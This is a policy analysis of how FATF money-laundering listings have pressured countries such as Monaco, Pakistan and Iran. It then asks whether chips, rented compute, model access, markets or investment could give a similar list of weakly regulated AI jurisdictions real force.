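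The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. In October 2018, Iran's parliament approved a bill to join the UN convention against terrorist financing, but two unelected councils blocked it. Iran's oil exports fell from more than two million barrels a day in early 2018 to a few hundred thousand in 2019. The FATF restored some of its measures against Iran in October 2019 and the rest in February 2020.

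By the time the FATF decided on countermeasures against Iran, American sanctions had already left little for them to restrict. The pandemic reached Iran in the same month as the decision, so there is no reliable way to separate the effect of the countermeasures from the effects of the sanctions and the pandemic.

Most of Iran's plan is still unfinished. FATF's October 2025 statement, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, lists six open items, from customer checks to action against unlicensed money transfer businesses. The most political item concerns an exemption in Iranian law for groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". FATF considers the exemption a loophole for terrorist financing, while much of Iran's leadership believes it protects allies whose cause is just, so technical help is unlikely to settle the dispute.

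Iran revived the two UN conventions in 2025, under President Masoud Pezeshkian, but ratified them with the reservations that the FATF rejects. Its four progress reports between January 2024 and August 2025 contained no material change to the action plan. The FATF then named two countermeasures in October 2025, and a year later there were four, according to Newsroom America.

Iran mostly fits the prediction that listing has little effect on a country that foreign banks have already left. But some of its leaders evidently believe that resolving the FATF's objections would help Iran trade with China, Russia and its neighbours, or at least remove an excuse for foreign banks to refuse Iranian business.

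### Comparing the six

| Country | Time on the list | What it had to lose | What best explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | 2 years 4 months | Its reputation and wealthy foreign clients | Fear for its financial sector, and enough money to reform |
| Nauru | 5 years 4 months | Income from shell banks, and access to dollars | A direct threat from the US Treasury |
| South Africa | 2 years 8 months | Investment and its banks' ties abroad | Pressure from business, and reforms the government already wanted |
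| Pakistan | 4 years 4 months | IMF loans, foreign borrowing and trade finance | Fear of the black list and of powerful states |
| Vietnam | Since June 2023 | Little that has visibly suffered so far | Weak pressure, a heavy task and perhaps resistance from officials |
| Iran | Countermeasures since 2009, except from 2016 to 2020 | Little that American sanctions had not already taken | Political objections, and a small reward for complying |

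Monaco fits the theory that fear of lost finance drives reform most clearly, and South Africa partly supports it. Vietnam and Iran support it indirectly, because under the theory reform should be slow where a listing does little damage or where most of the damage has already happened. Pakistan fits only a looser version of the theory, because although its leaders clearly feared for the economy, the figures they quoted were unreliable, and much of the danger came from particular governments and the IMF rather than from banks acting alone.

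Nauru fits the theory least well, although it was the smallest of the six and had almost no other income. Banks cut it off and the FATF listed it, but its shell banks survived until the United States intervened. Banks were already refusing the same business that the FATF wanted Nauru to close, so the government had little legitimate finance left to protect by closing it.

Countries' ability to reform also explains part of the pattern. Monaco and South Africa had professional regulators and a fairly short list of tasks, while Vietnam needed to change many laws and institutions at once. A government eager to leave the list can still take four years, and a quick exit may only mean that the FATF required little change.

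These six countries were chosen for their contrasts, so they can't be used to estimate how often listing works. Replacing Monaco and South Africa with Haiti and Yemen would make the lists look nearly useless. The six also don't include a country that avoided listing after an equally bad evaluation, so we can't tell from them what Monaco or South Africa would have done if they hadn't been listed.

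## Which countries are listed, which are not, and who bears the cost

Pakistan's government claimed that its rivals had put it on the grey list for political reasons. If the FATF often listed countries for political reasons, banks would have little reason to treat the lists as a guide to risk. Poorer countries are heavily overrepresented on the lists, and no great power has appeared on either since 2010. But poorer countries also get worse ratings, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

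### How the FATF chooses countries to review

Most countries enter the listing process after an evaluation in which their low grades reach set numerical limits. The FATF can also review a country that stays outside its regional body or blocks publication of its evaluation. A member or a regional body can also nominate a country because of a specific risk, as four governments did with Pakistan in 2018. Nominations depend much more on the members' judgement than a count of low grades does.

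The FATF also considers the size of a country's financial sector. It used to give priority to countries with at least $5 billion in financial assets. In October 2024 the FATF (2024) announced new criteria for the fifth round of evaluations. A country with bad enough ratings now gets priority if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is an FATF member.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks.
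- Its broad money, roughly all the cash and bank deposits in the country, exceeds $10 billion.

The FATF will not prioritize countries the United Nations classes as least developed for review unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. Even then, it can give them two years to work on reforms, instead of the usual one, before it decides whether to list them.

A middle-income country with terrible ratings and a $7 billion financial sector was a priority under the old limit but isn't under the new one, unless it joins the FATF. The FATF expects that the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. That forecast is still untested, because every country now on the grey list entered it under the old criteria.

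Tom Keatinge of the British think tank RUSI says in its *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that the FATF should also apply higher standards to the international financial centres that help dirty money move. The new criteria change which badly rated countries the FATF reviews first, but a rich financial centre with good ratings is no more likely to be listed than before.

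Sparing the poorest countries from listing may also hurt them. The FATF argues that dirty money harms them most, because it drains funds from schools and hospitals. If listing helps governments reform, some of the countries that most need reform will no longer get that help.

### Rich members, poorer listed countries

The FATF's members and the countries on its grey list differ greatly in income, by the World Bank's and United Nations' classifications.

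| | FATF members (38 countries and territories) | Grey list after October 2026 (18) |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | About three-quarters | 2 (British Virgin Islands and Kuwait) |
| Least developed at the start of 2026 | None | 6 (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) |
| African | 1 (South Africa) | 4 |

Their financial sectors differ even more. Vietnam probably has the largest banking system on the grey list, with broad money of several hundred billion dollars, compared with more than $20 trillion in the United States and more than $40 trillion in China. In their study of payments, Collin and colleagues also found that the poorest countries were the most likely to be listed, with rates as high as 40% among those with incomes below $20,000 per person.

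Differences in ratings explain at least part of this. In the FATF's 2022 figures, members did about three times as well on effectiveness as countries that belonged only to regional bodies. The FATF also lists its own members. Since 2010 it has grey-listed Argentina, Greece, Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye (twice), all members at the time.

None of those five is a great power, though. The FATF listed Russia in 2000, before it was a member, but has not listed it since it joined. It has listed several British territories, including Gibraltar and the Cayman Islands, but never Britain. Britain's 2018 evaluation was among the best of its round, so that difference may be deserved. A good test of bias would compare members and non-members with equally bad ratings and financial sectors of similar size.

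Membership also gives a country influence over the outcome. Ibekaku-Nwagwu notes that the plenary decides by consensus and can overrule an evaluation's findings. A member with a few determined allies can therefore delay a decision, while Angola and Nepal have no seats of their own. In June 2026 the FATF launched a Global Strategy Group made up of its president and the chairs of the regional bodies. The group advises the FATF but does not decide which countries are listed.

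### Russia

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The FATF (2024) repeated its reasons on the second anniversary of the invasion. It said the war ran counter to its principles of promoting the security and integrity of the financial system, and cited reports of arms trading with countries under UN sanctions and of cyberattacks from Russia. It did not base the suspension on an evaluation of Russia's banks, police or courts.

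Russia's suspension does not require foreign banks to do anything. Russia must still follow the Recommendations and pay its dues, and it keeps its rights in the Eurasian regional body. The FATF also warned of Russia's growing financial links with countries under countermeasures and asked all governments to "remain vigilant", without specifying any checks.

Ukraine wanted Russia listed. Olga Polyakova, deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that Russia had faced 14 nominations for the lists, according to *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. She called the nominations political and said they had no formal grounds. She also said that Russia had ranked among the five best countries in its 2019 evaluation and that its next evaluation would be in 2028.

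OSW's *Russia added to the EU’s ‘blacklist’ of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, says that countries cooperating closely with Russia blocked repeated Western attempts to have FATF list it. RBC-Ukraine's *EU to blacklist Russia over money laundering* (2025), citing Politico, names Brazil, India, China and South Africa, all of which are FATF members.

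The European Union acted alone in adding Russia to its own high-risk list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025) bases the listing on three weaknesses. First, Russia's financial intelligence unit answers directly to the president, and Russia has restricted cooperation with "unfriendly countries". Second, recent reforms have made company ownership harder to trace. Third, Russia's rules on crypto assets fall short of the FATF's standards.

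Some of these problems arose after 2019, so a good rating from that year is weak evidence against them. But the Commission's case also has weaknesses. It rests on a preliminary analysis of "immediately available information", which the Commission began under a new rule for countries suspended from the FATF. Russia was the only such country. The EU's list also excludes EU members, so Bulgaria never appeared on it despite spending three years on the FATF's grey list.

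The cases of Pakistan and Russia suggest that the outcome of a nomination depends partly on alliances. China reportedly objected to listing Pakistan and then gave way, but the opponents of listing Russia did not. An evaluation in 2028 would be a better test of impartiality, because the numerical limits would apply and the FATF would have to justify ignoring them.

### The United States

In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for ownership transparency, because people could easily set up American companies without revealing their owners. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 over President Trump's veto. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to report their real owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting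 Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The compliance news service GRIP reported that the FATF raised its rating of American law on ownership transparency to "largely compliant".

The Treasury then dismantled most of the system. It exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, but only their non-American owners. In *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, Randall (2026) puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9%. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information Americans had already reported.

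Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change relieved millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden without compromising national security (Bramwell, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). The change also removed much of what had justified the better rating.

FATF assessors visited the United States in March 2026, when the temporary exemption was already in force (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that they again rated ownership transparency "low" and that the FATF placed the country in enhanced follow-up. Enhanced follow-up means closer monitoring and more frequent reports to the plenary. Many members went through it in the fourth round. The next full evaluation should come in about 2032 if the FATF keeps to its six-year cycle.

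The United States was criticized, but the low rating alone does not show that it was spared a listing. One low grade is well short of the six that normally qualify a country for review, and few countries do well on ownership.

The United States is deleting most of its company ownership register, which is still awkward for the FATF because at least nine of the 18 grey-listed countries have some task concerning company ownership. To leave the list, Kuwait must complete a three-item action plan, and one item is to make sure that its ownership register is accurate and to punish those who file false information.

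Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asks whether the FATF would ever grey-list the United States, and whether Washington would respond with "reform or bluster". There are good reasons to doubt both a listing and reform. The United States takes part in the consensus, and other countries fear a listing largely because their banks need dollars, which is not a worry for American banks.

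### Lost accounts and dearer remittances

When a foreign bank stops doing business with a country, importers and migrants' families usually feel the effects before government ministers do. A company that sends migrants' earnings home needs a bank account in the country where they work. If its bank closes the account, the company has to find a more expensive route or stop serving some places. In a hypothetical case, a worker who sends home $200 a month would pay $72 more a year if the fee rose from 6% to 9%.

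Such costs are difficult to link to the lists. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis in Britain relied on to support their relatives. Somalia was not on either FATF list. Barclays was worried about the companies' controls and its own legal risk. Pavlidis (2023) argues in *The dark side of anti-money laundering* that the FATF's standards can worsen de-risking and financial exclusion but are not their only cause.

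Collin and colleagues found no clear change in remittances to grey-listed countries. But families might send the same amount and pay a higher fee, which would not show up in figures on the amounts sent. Grey-listing could therefore plausibly make remittances more expensive, though there is little evidence that it does.

### Aid and World Bank lending

Researchers commissioned by the German development agency GIZ examined whether listing affected aid and public lending, using annual data on 177 countries from 2000 to 2020 and allowing for fixed differences between countries. They divided those years into four periods according to the wording of the FATF's public statements, and they examined the year of listing, the time on the list and the year of delisting separately.

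Aid and World Bank lending tended to be lower around a listing and often stayed lower after the country left the list. The lending included the Bank's ordinary loans, which go mostly to middle-income countries, and its cheap credits for the poorest. From 2016, aid fell around listing and delisting but rose while countries carried out their action plans. Donors may have paid for some of the reforms, perhaps with money they would otherwise have spent on something else.

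The researchers offer several explanations. Officials may hesitate to approve loans while a country's status is uncertain. The weaknesses that worry the FATF may also worry lenders, who would have reduced lending even without a listing. Ministers busy with an action plan may have less time to negotiate loans.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. Growing countries often receive less aid as they become richer, and they may also find it easier to complete reforms and leave the list, which would make delisting look harmful. The study tested many outcomes in four periods, so some correlations probably arose by chance. It is also inconsistent about World Bank lending between 2010 and 2015, reporting a reduction after delisting in the results but an increase in the later discussion.

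Case-Ruchala and Nance, by contrast, found no significant effect on World Bank aid. A possible loss of aid matters because the poorest countries can least afford it, but the two studies together do not establish that listing reduces aid.

### Charities

The FATF wants governments to stop terrorists from using charities to raise or move money. Early versions of its Recommendation on charities described them as particularly vulnerable, and some governments responded by heavily regulating the whole sector. Pavlidis counts the unwarranted targeting of non-profit organisations among the standards' harmful side effects.

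A government can also use the FATF as cover for controls it wants for other reasons. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law that it presented as a response to the FATF's demands. The law allowed the interior minister to suspend charity workers facing terrorism charges, and human rights groups feared it would silence critics. The FATF still grey-listed Türkiye ten months later.

In 2016 the FATF stopped describing charities as particularly vulnerable, and in 2023 it told governments more clearly to concentrate on the few organisations at real risk. In current action plans, it asks Haiti, Iraq and Lebanon to monitor charities without disrupting their legitimate work, and it asks Kenya to revise its rules for the same reason. Listing can therefore push a government to loosen controls on charities as well as to tighten them.

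### What the FATF has changed

The FATF has also changed its advice to banks by adding two reassurances, which it now repeats in every grey-list statement. The one about enhanced due diligence dates from October 2019 and the one about de-risking from 2022.

Some of the FATF's own members undercut this advice. The European Commission and many EU governments take part in its consensus decisions, yet EU law makes extra checks compulsory for most grey-listed countries. The checks also come late, usually after a country has spent a year or more fixing the faults its evaluators found. If the aim were to protect banks from risk, requiring checks when the evaluation is published would make more sense.

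In June 2026, the FATF amended Recommendation 6, on terrorist sanctions, to add an exemption for humanitarian aid. The exemption comes from two UN Security Council resolutions, the first adopted in December 2022. It covers goods and services as well as money, so an aid agency could pay for fuel or port services in an area controlled by a sanctioned group without breaking the rules on freezing assets. But the exemption does not oblige a bank to make the payment, and a bank that finds the checks too expensive can still refuse.

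The FATF has also tried to make its standards less of an obstacle to ordinary customers. In 2025 it amended Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. The following June it gave observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies. Observers can argue for cheaper and simpler rules in FATF meetings, but the members make the decisions.

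## Whether anything in AI gives a list the force that banking gives the FATF

Researchers disagree about how often banks drop a country because of an FATF listing, but banks clearly have something to withhold. A list of weakly regulated AI jurisdictions would need an equivalent that a listed country could not easily replace and that companies would withdraw without a government order. The most likely candidates are advanced chips, rented compute, access to the leading models, access to large consumer markets, and investment.

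### Advanced chips

The supply of chips is more concentrated than that of any other AI input. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Most of this chain uses American technology, so the US government can require a licence even for chips made and sold abroad.

A country that loses access to US chips has poor substitutes. Two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55–75% below Nvidia's 2022 H100, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). Their designers also compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited production capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer.

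A correspondent bank can stop a country's payments immediately, but Nvidia can only refuse new orders, and the chips it has already sold keep working. A listed country would therefore fall behind gradually as its chips aged, and a government that expected to be listed could stock up first. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. It warns that chip manufacturing may have become less concentrated by then.

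Nvidia would have little reason to act on a public rating. A bank may be fined for handling dirty money, and its business with a small country may bring in less than the checks cost. A chip supplier faces no fine if its customer's government supervises AI badly, and a single data centre can order hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly called the American export controls a failure in 2025. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could refuse a small country and lose little money because another buyer would buy the chips, but it would probably wait for a government to ask.

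### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent the advanced chips they were not allowed to import. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

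The Bureau changed its position on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

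China had come to depend heavily on this market. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, with about two-thirds of the overseas demand going to South-east Asia. That would put about 15% of China's compute in the region.

Within days, the rule led Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, to drop a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

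This shows that rented compute can provide leverage, but here the leverage came from a legal order. US officials had worried openly about China's access to chips since at least 2022, and data-centre operators in South-east Asia rented to Chinese companies anyway. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or as much as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. If operators shunned customers whenever a powerful government expressed concern, that share should be much smaller.

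A list of countries would also have a gap that the American rule avoids. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it covers data centres anywhere in the world. Listing Indonesia would only have led Moonshot to look elsewhere, which it was already doing. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described its search for chips in Europe two weeks before the rule took effect. There may be illegal routes too. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

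The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as places where chips are unusually likely to be diverted. Under the rule, buyers there now need a licence for advanced chips unless they belong to a company headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the department says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion".

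This is probably the closest AI equivalent of the FATF's lists that has real consequences. But a single government compiles it, and it concerns the diversion of chips to China, so a country with excellent AI safety rules could still be named because its customs service was weak.

Malaysia shows how quickly a host government may respond to a blacklisting. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related firms. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centres not to serve any of them. Malaysia had a lot to protect, since data centres and cloud computing had made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of the year.

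### Access to the leading models

The most capable models belong to a few American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies already refuse customers from some countries. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked developers in China and other unsupported places from using its models. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that were majority-owned by owners in such places. No law specifically required either step, so this is the best example in AI of private firms voluntarily cutting off a country.

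The example is still limited because both companies had commercial and security reasons to keep their models away from Chinese rivals, and neither was responding to a rating of how well China oversees AI. A poor rating might persuade them to leave a small country where they earned little, but they would be much less likely to leave India, where a competitor would take their customers.

Losing access to other companies' models can hurt a developer that relies on distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. American companies have become better at preventing this, and The Business Times reports that their safeguards helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI instead released a model built on an older, smaller one, and says the new model performs as well as models about three times its size.

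Most countries want to use AI rather than build the best model, and they could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. Nobody can take a downloaded model back. Running one requires far less compute than training it, so a listed government could serve its ministries from a modest data centre of its own, which customer checks at cloud companies would not detect.

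Falling prices shorten the loss. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $13,000 with a leading model today would cost about $1,000 in a year, quite possibly with a model that no company could withhold. A delay of several months would matter to a company competing at the frontier or a country defending itself against hackers who have newer models, but much less to a tax office that wanted help answering letters.

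The US government has also given up trying to control the models themselves. A January 2025 rule covered exports of chips and some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the controls on weights in November 2026.

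### Consumer markets and the import ban

Governments control access to consumer markets, so restricting that access hardly depends on private firms' choices. An AI company that lost the United States and the European Union would have few comparable places to sell. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that members ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They cite research finding that international treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

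Customs officers could not enforce such a ban by inspecting goods. If a furniture maker in a certified country designs a chair with a model from an uncertified country, the chair contains no trace of the model. The same is true of a medicine whose inventors used AI to choose the molecule, or a shirt from a factory that schedules its shifts with a chatbot. Software sold over the internet does not pass through customs.

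Trager and colleagues recognise that certified and uncertified products can be hard to tell apart. They point to the timber trade, where the Forest Stewardship Council certifies sustainable wood and has auditors trace it from forest to shop through a chain of certified traders. They also note that developers can mark a digital file to show where it came from.

Wood is much easier to trace than an AI model. A log can only be in one place, and a sawmill that sells more certified planks than its certified logs could produce can be asked to account for the difference. A company can copy a model any number of times, retrain it slightly and rename it. A new model distilled from an uncertified one may contain none of the original's weights. Even well-informed people disagree about where a model's abilities came from. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu,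 July 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models to build Kimi K3.

A narrower ban could work. Carmakers and makers of medical devices already need approval to sell their products, and a regulator could require them to declare which AI models a product runs on, where the developer trained them, and who can update them. The US Commerce Department took a similar approach in January 2025, when it issued a rule banning certain Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected vehicles, starting with the 2027 model year, and requiring importers and manufacturers to declare that they comply. A false declaration is a legal risk for a large company, so the authorities don't have to inspect every car for the software.

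Governments could also act directly against well-known AI services. If a chatbot's developer is based in an uncertified state, app stores can remove the app and cloud companies can stop hosting it. The ban would then cover AI services and products that contain a known model, but it would have to exempt everything made with AI's help. This threat is much weaker than the one in the original proposal, but it would still matter to a state whose AI companies export their services.

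### Investment

Money for AI comes from many more sources than chips do. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans made jointly by several banks) for South-east Asian data centres since 2023. Banks in the region provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. If Western lenders withdrew, others could replace at least some of their money. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a single loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in the region.

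Investors in Malaysia have nevertheless become more careful since the American rule. Samuel Tan, a property consultant quoted by Mustaffa, said capital had "become more selective" and projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. Another source, a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia might never be built.

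Lenders were reacting to the danger that a project's main tenant would not get a licence. This looks rather like market enforcement, since the rule doesn't order banks to stop lending, but a low rating for AI oversight would have the same effect only if lenders expected a government to act on it.

Moonshot's fundraising suggests that bad publicity has less effect. According to *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026), the company was considering a $5 billion share sale in Hong Kong in September 2026, less than two months after the allegations about Kimi K3, and Western banks were helping to arrange it. Investors may have cared more about the company's prospects than about the accusations.

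| What a country could lose | Who controls it | How easily the country could replace it | Would private firms act on a rating alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, under American and allied export law | With difficulty | Unlikely |
| Rented compute | Many cloud and data-centre companies, most of them using American chips | Fairly easily, unless the law covers every host | Unlikely while the business is profitable |
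| The leading models | A few American companies | Easily for ordinary uses, with a delay of some months | Possibly, in small markets |
| Consumer markets | Governments, especially the largest | With difficulty for exporters | Mostly not up to them |
| Investment | Banks and investors in many countries | Fairly easily | Only if they expect legal trouble |

### A small country with one large data centre

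In a hypothetical example, a small country hosts a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, all rented to one foreign developer. The Liquid Compute index put the actual rental price of a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026, so the operator earns about $676 million a year. The government receives $60 million of this in taxes and electricity charges. It has no AI regulator, and one would cost $10 million a year.

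If an international body grey-listed the country but no government attached a penalty, ministers could reasonably ignore the listing. The developer would continue training its models, and Nvidia would accept the operator's next order. The operator's lenders might ask for another half a percentage point of interest on a $500 million loan, which would cost the operator $2.5 million a year and the government almost nothing. The developer may even have come because nobody in the country asks questions about its models, in which case the listing would confirm its reason for coming.

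Suppose instead that the United States requires a licence for new chips going to any grey-listed country. Nvidia sells the chips elsewhere and loses little. The developer can keep using the 10,000 chips already installed, but it wants newer ones for its next model, so it starts looking for another host. The country keeps its $60 million for a while and then gradually loses it. If the developer would accept supervision, a regulator costing $10 million is clearly worth paying for. If it would leave rather than accept supervision, the country might lose this customer either way, and ministers would have to decide whether a regulated data centre could attract a new one.

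The loss also depends on who else wants the chips. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres began offering capacity to American customers after the November rule. By 24 November, the price of a B300 had fallen 7% in under a month, to $7.19 an hour, though other things may have contributed. If our operator lost its tenant, spent three months finding another and then charged the lower price, it would lose $169 million in rent at first and $46 million a year after that. This would be painful for the operator, but the government's share of the loss would be roughly $15 million and then $4 million a year, which is less than the cost of the regulator.

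A ban on selling models trained in listed countries would be harder to escape, because it would also drive away replacement tenants. No developer that hoped to sell its models in Europe or America would train them in the country, however cheap the chips. The whole $676 million would be at risk. The authorities would need to know where developers had trained their models, but they could demand records as a condition of selling, which is more practical than searching containers at a port.

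| What follows the listing | The host country | The foreign developer | The chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity only | Slightly dearer loans for the operator | Stays | Keeps selling |
| Licences for new chips | Gradual loss of business | Moves its next project | Sells elsewhere |
| Large markets refuse models trained there | Rapid loss of current and future tenants | Leaves unless it sells only in other markets | Loses one customer |

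A grey-listed country needs foreign banks, whereas the host country sells compute to foreigners, who can go elsewhere, and buys chips that it cannot get anywhere else. For a listing to have force, a government would therefore have to back it with a threat to either the country's future chip supply or its customers' access to their markets.

### Where the leverage is strong, weak or absent

Countries that host data centres for foreigners and rely on American chips are the easiest to pressure. Malaysia and Thailand are examples, since more than 45% of the data-centre capacity in each is linked to China. Both have invested heavily in an industry whose growth Washington can stop. Small states whose AI companies sell abroad would also be vulnerable if the largest markets acted together.

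Countries that mainly use AI have less to lose from a listing. They might lose access to the newest models and some investment, but they could download an open-weight model and run it on chips they already own. They also train few powerful models, so there would be less reason to list them.

Pressure could slow China but probably not force it to adopt foreign rules, because it has its own models and chips and a huge domestic market. It can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which Garcia Herrero expects to matter in talks before China's trade truce with the United States ends on 10 January 2027. The Netherlands and Taiwan are much smaller, but other countries would hesitate to cut them off because the chip supply depends on them.

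Other countries have almost no leverage over the United States. Its companies own the leading models and design the best chips, and its government decides who may buy those chips. Other countries could restrict American AI services in their own markets, but many of their businesses rely on those services and would suffer too.

The FATF has little hold over the United States, but the small offshore centres it first targeted were easy to threaten and made up a large part of the problem it saw. In AI, by contrast, American and Chinese companies develop most of the powerful models, and the places that are easiest to threaten mostly rent computing hardware to those companies.

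## Whether countries' oversight of AI could be rated fairly and in time

Governments willing to withhold chips or market access would still have to decide which countries deserved it. The FATF judges countries against forty Recommendations and eleven outcomes, which more than 200 jurisdictions have accepted. AI has no such agreed standards. It also changes much faster than money laundering, so a rating could be out of date by the time anyone acted on it.

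### Rules for companies, but none for states

The FATF's Recommendations set out which laws governments should pass and enforce. The strongest AI laws instead set rules for companies, and each reflects the choices of one legislature.

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks) if a model carries "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The United States has no binding federal law for frontier AI, so several states have written their own.

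| Law | What developers of the most powerful models must do | How the authorities can respond |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Test models themselves, restrict sales, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Fines |
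| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Fines |

None of these laws sets out what other governments should require. The most recent attempt at common commitments is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026 (Élysée, 2026), in which six countries and ten companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

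The signatories of Macron's Paris Call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks a means of enforcement. The lack of limits is the bigger problem for a rating body, because it could hardly ever show that a country had broken its promise.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20's support helped create today's FATF lists, so its backing could matter a lot, but the process would be slow. Suppose the G20 agreed on the idea at the end of 2027, experts took a year to write the standard, and the first evaluations took another year. If listing followed seventeen months later, the shortest gap among the FATF's four recent cases, the first countries would be listed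 in spring 2031.

### What an assessor could grade from legal texts

A desk review of AI laws is possible, because researchers have done something close to one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the EU and nineteen other places, including Brazil, Britain, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. None of the twenty hosts a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that line.

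The team looked for four kinds of rule: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models, prohibitions, and duties to report serious incidents. They found 382 provisions, only 22% of them in binding law. Seven jurisdictions (Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland) had no binding law on general-purpose AI.

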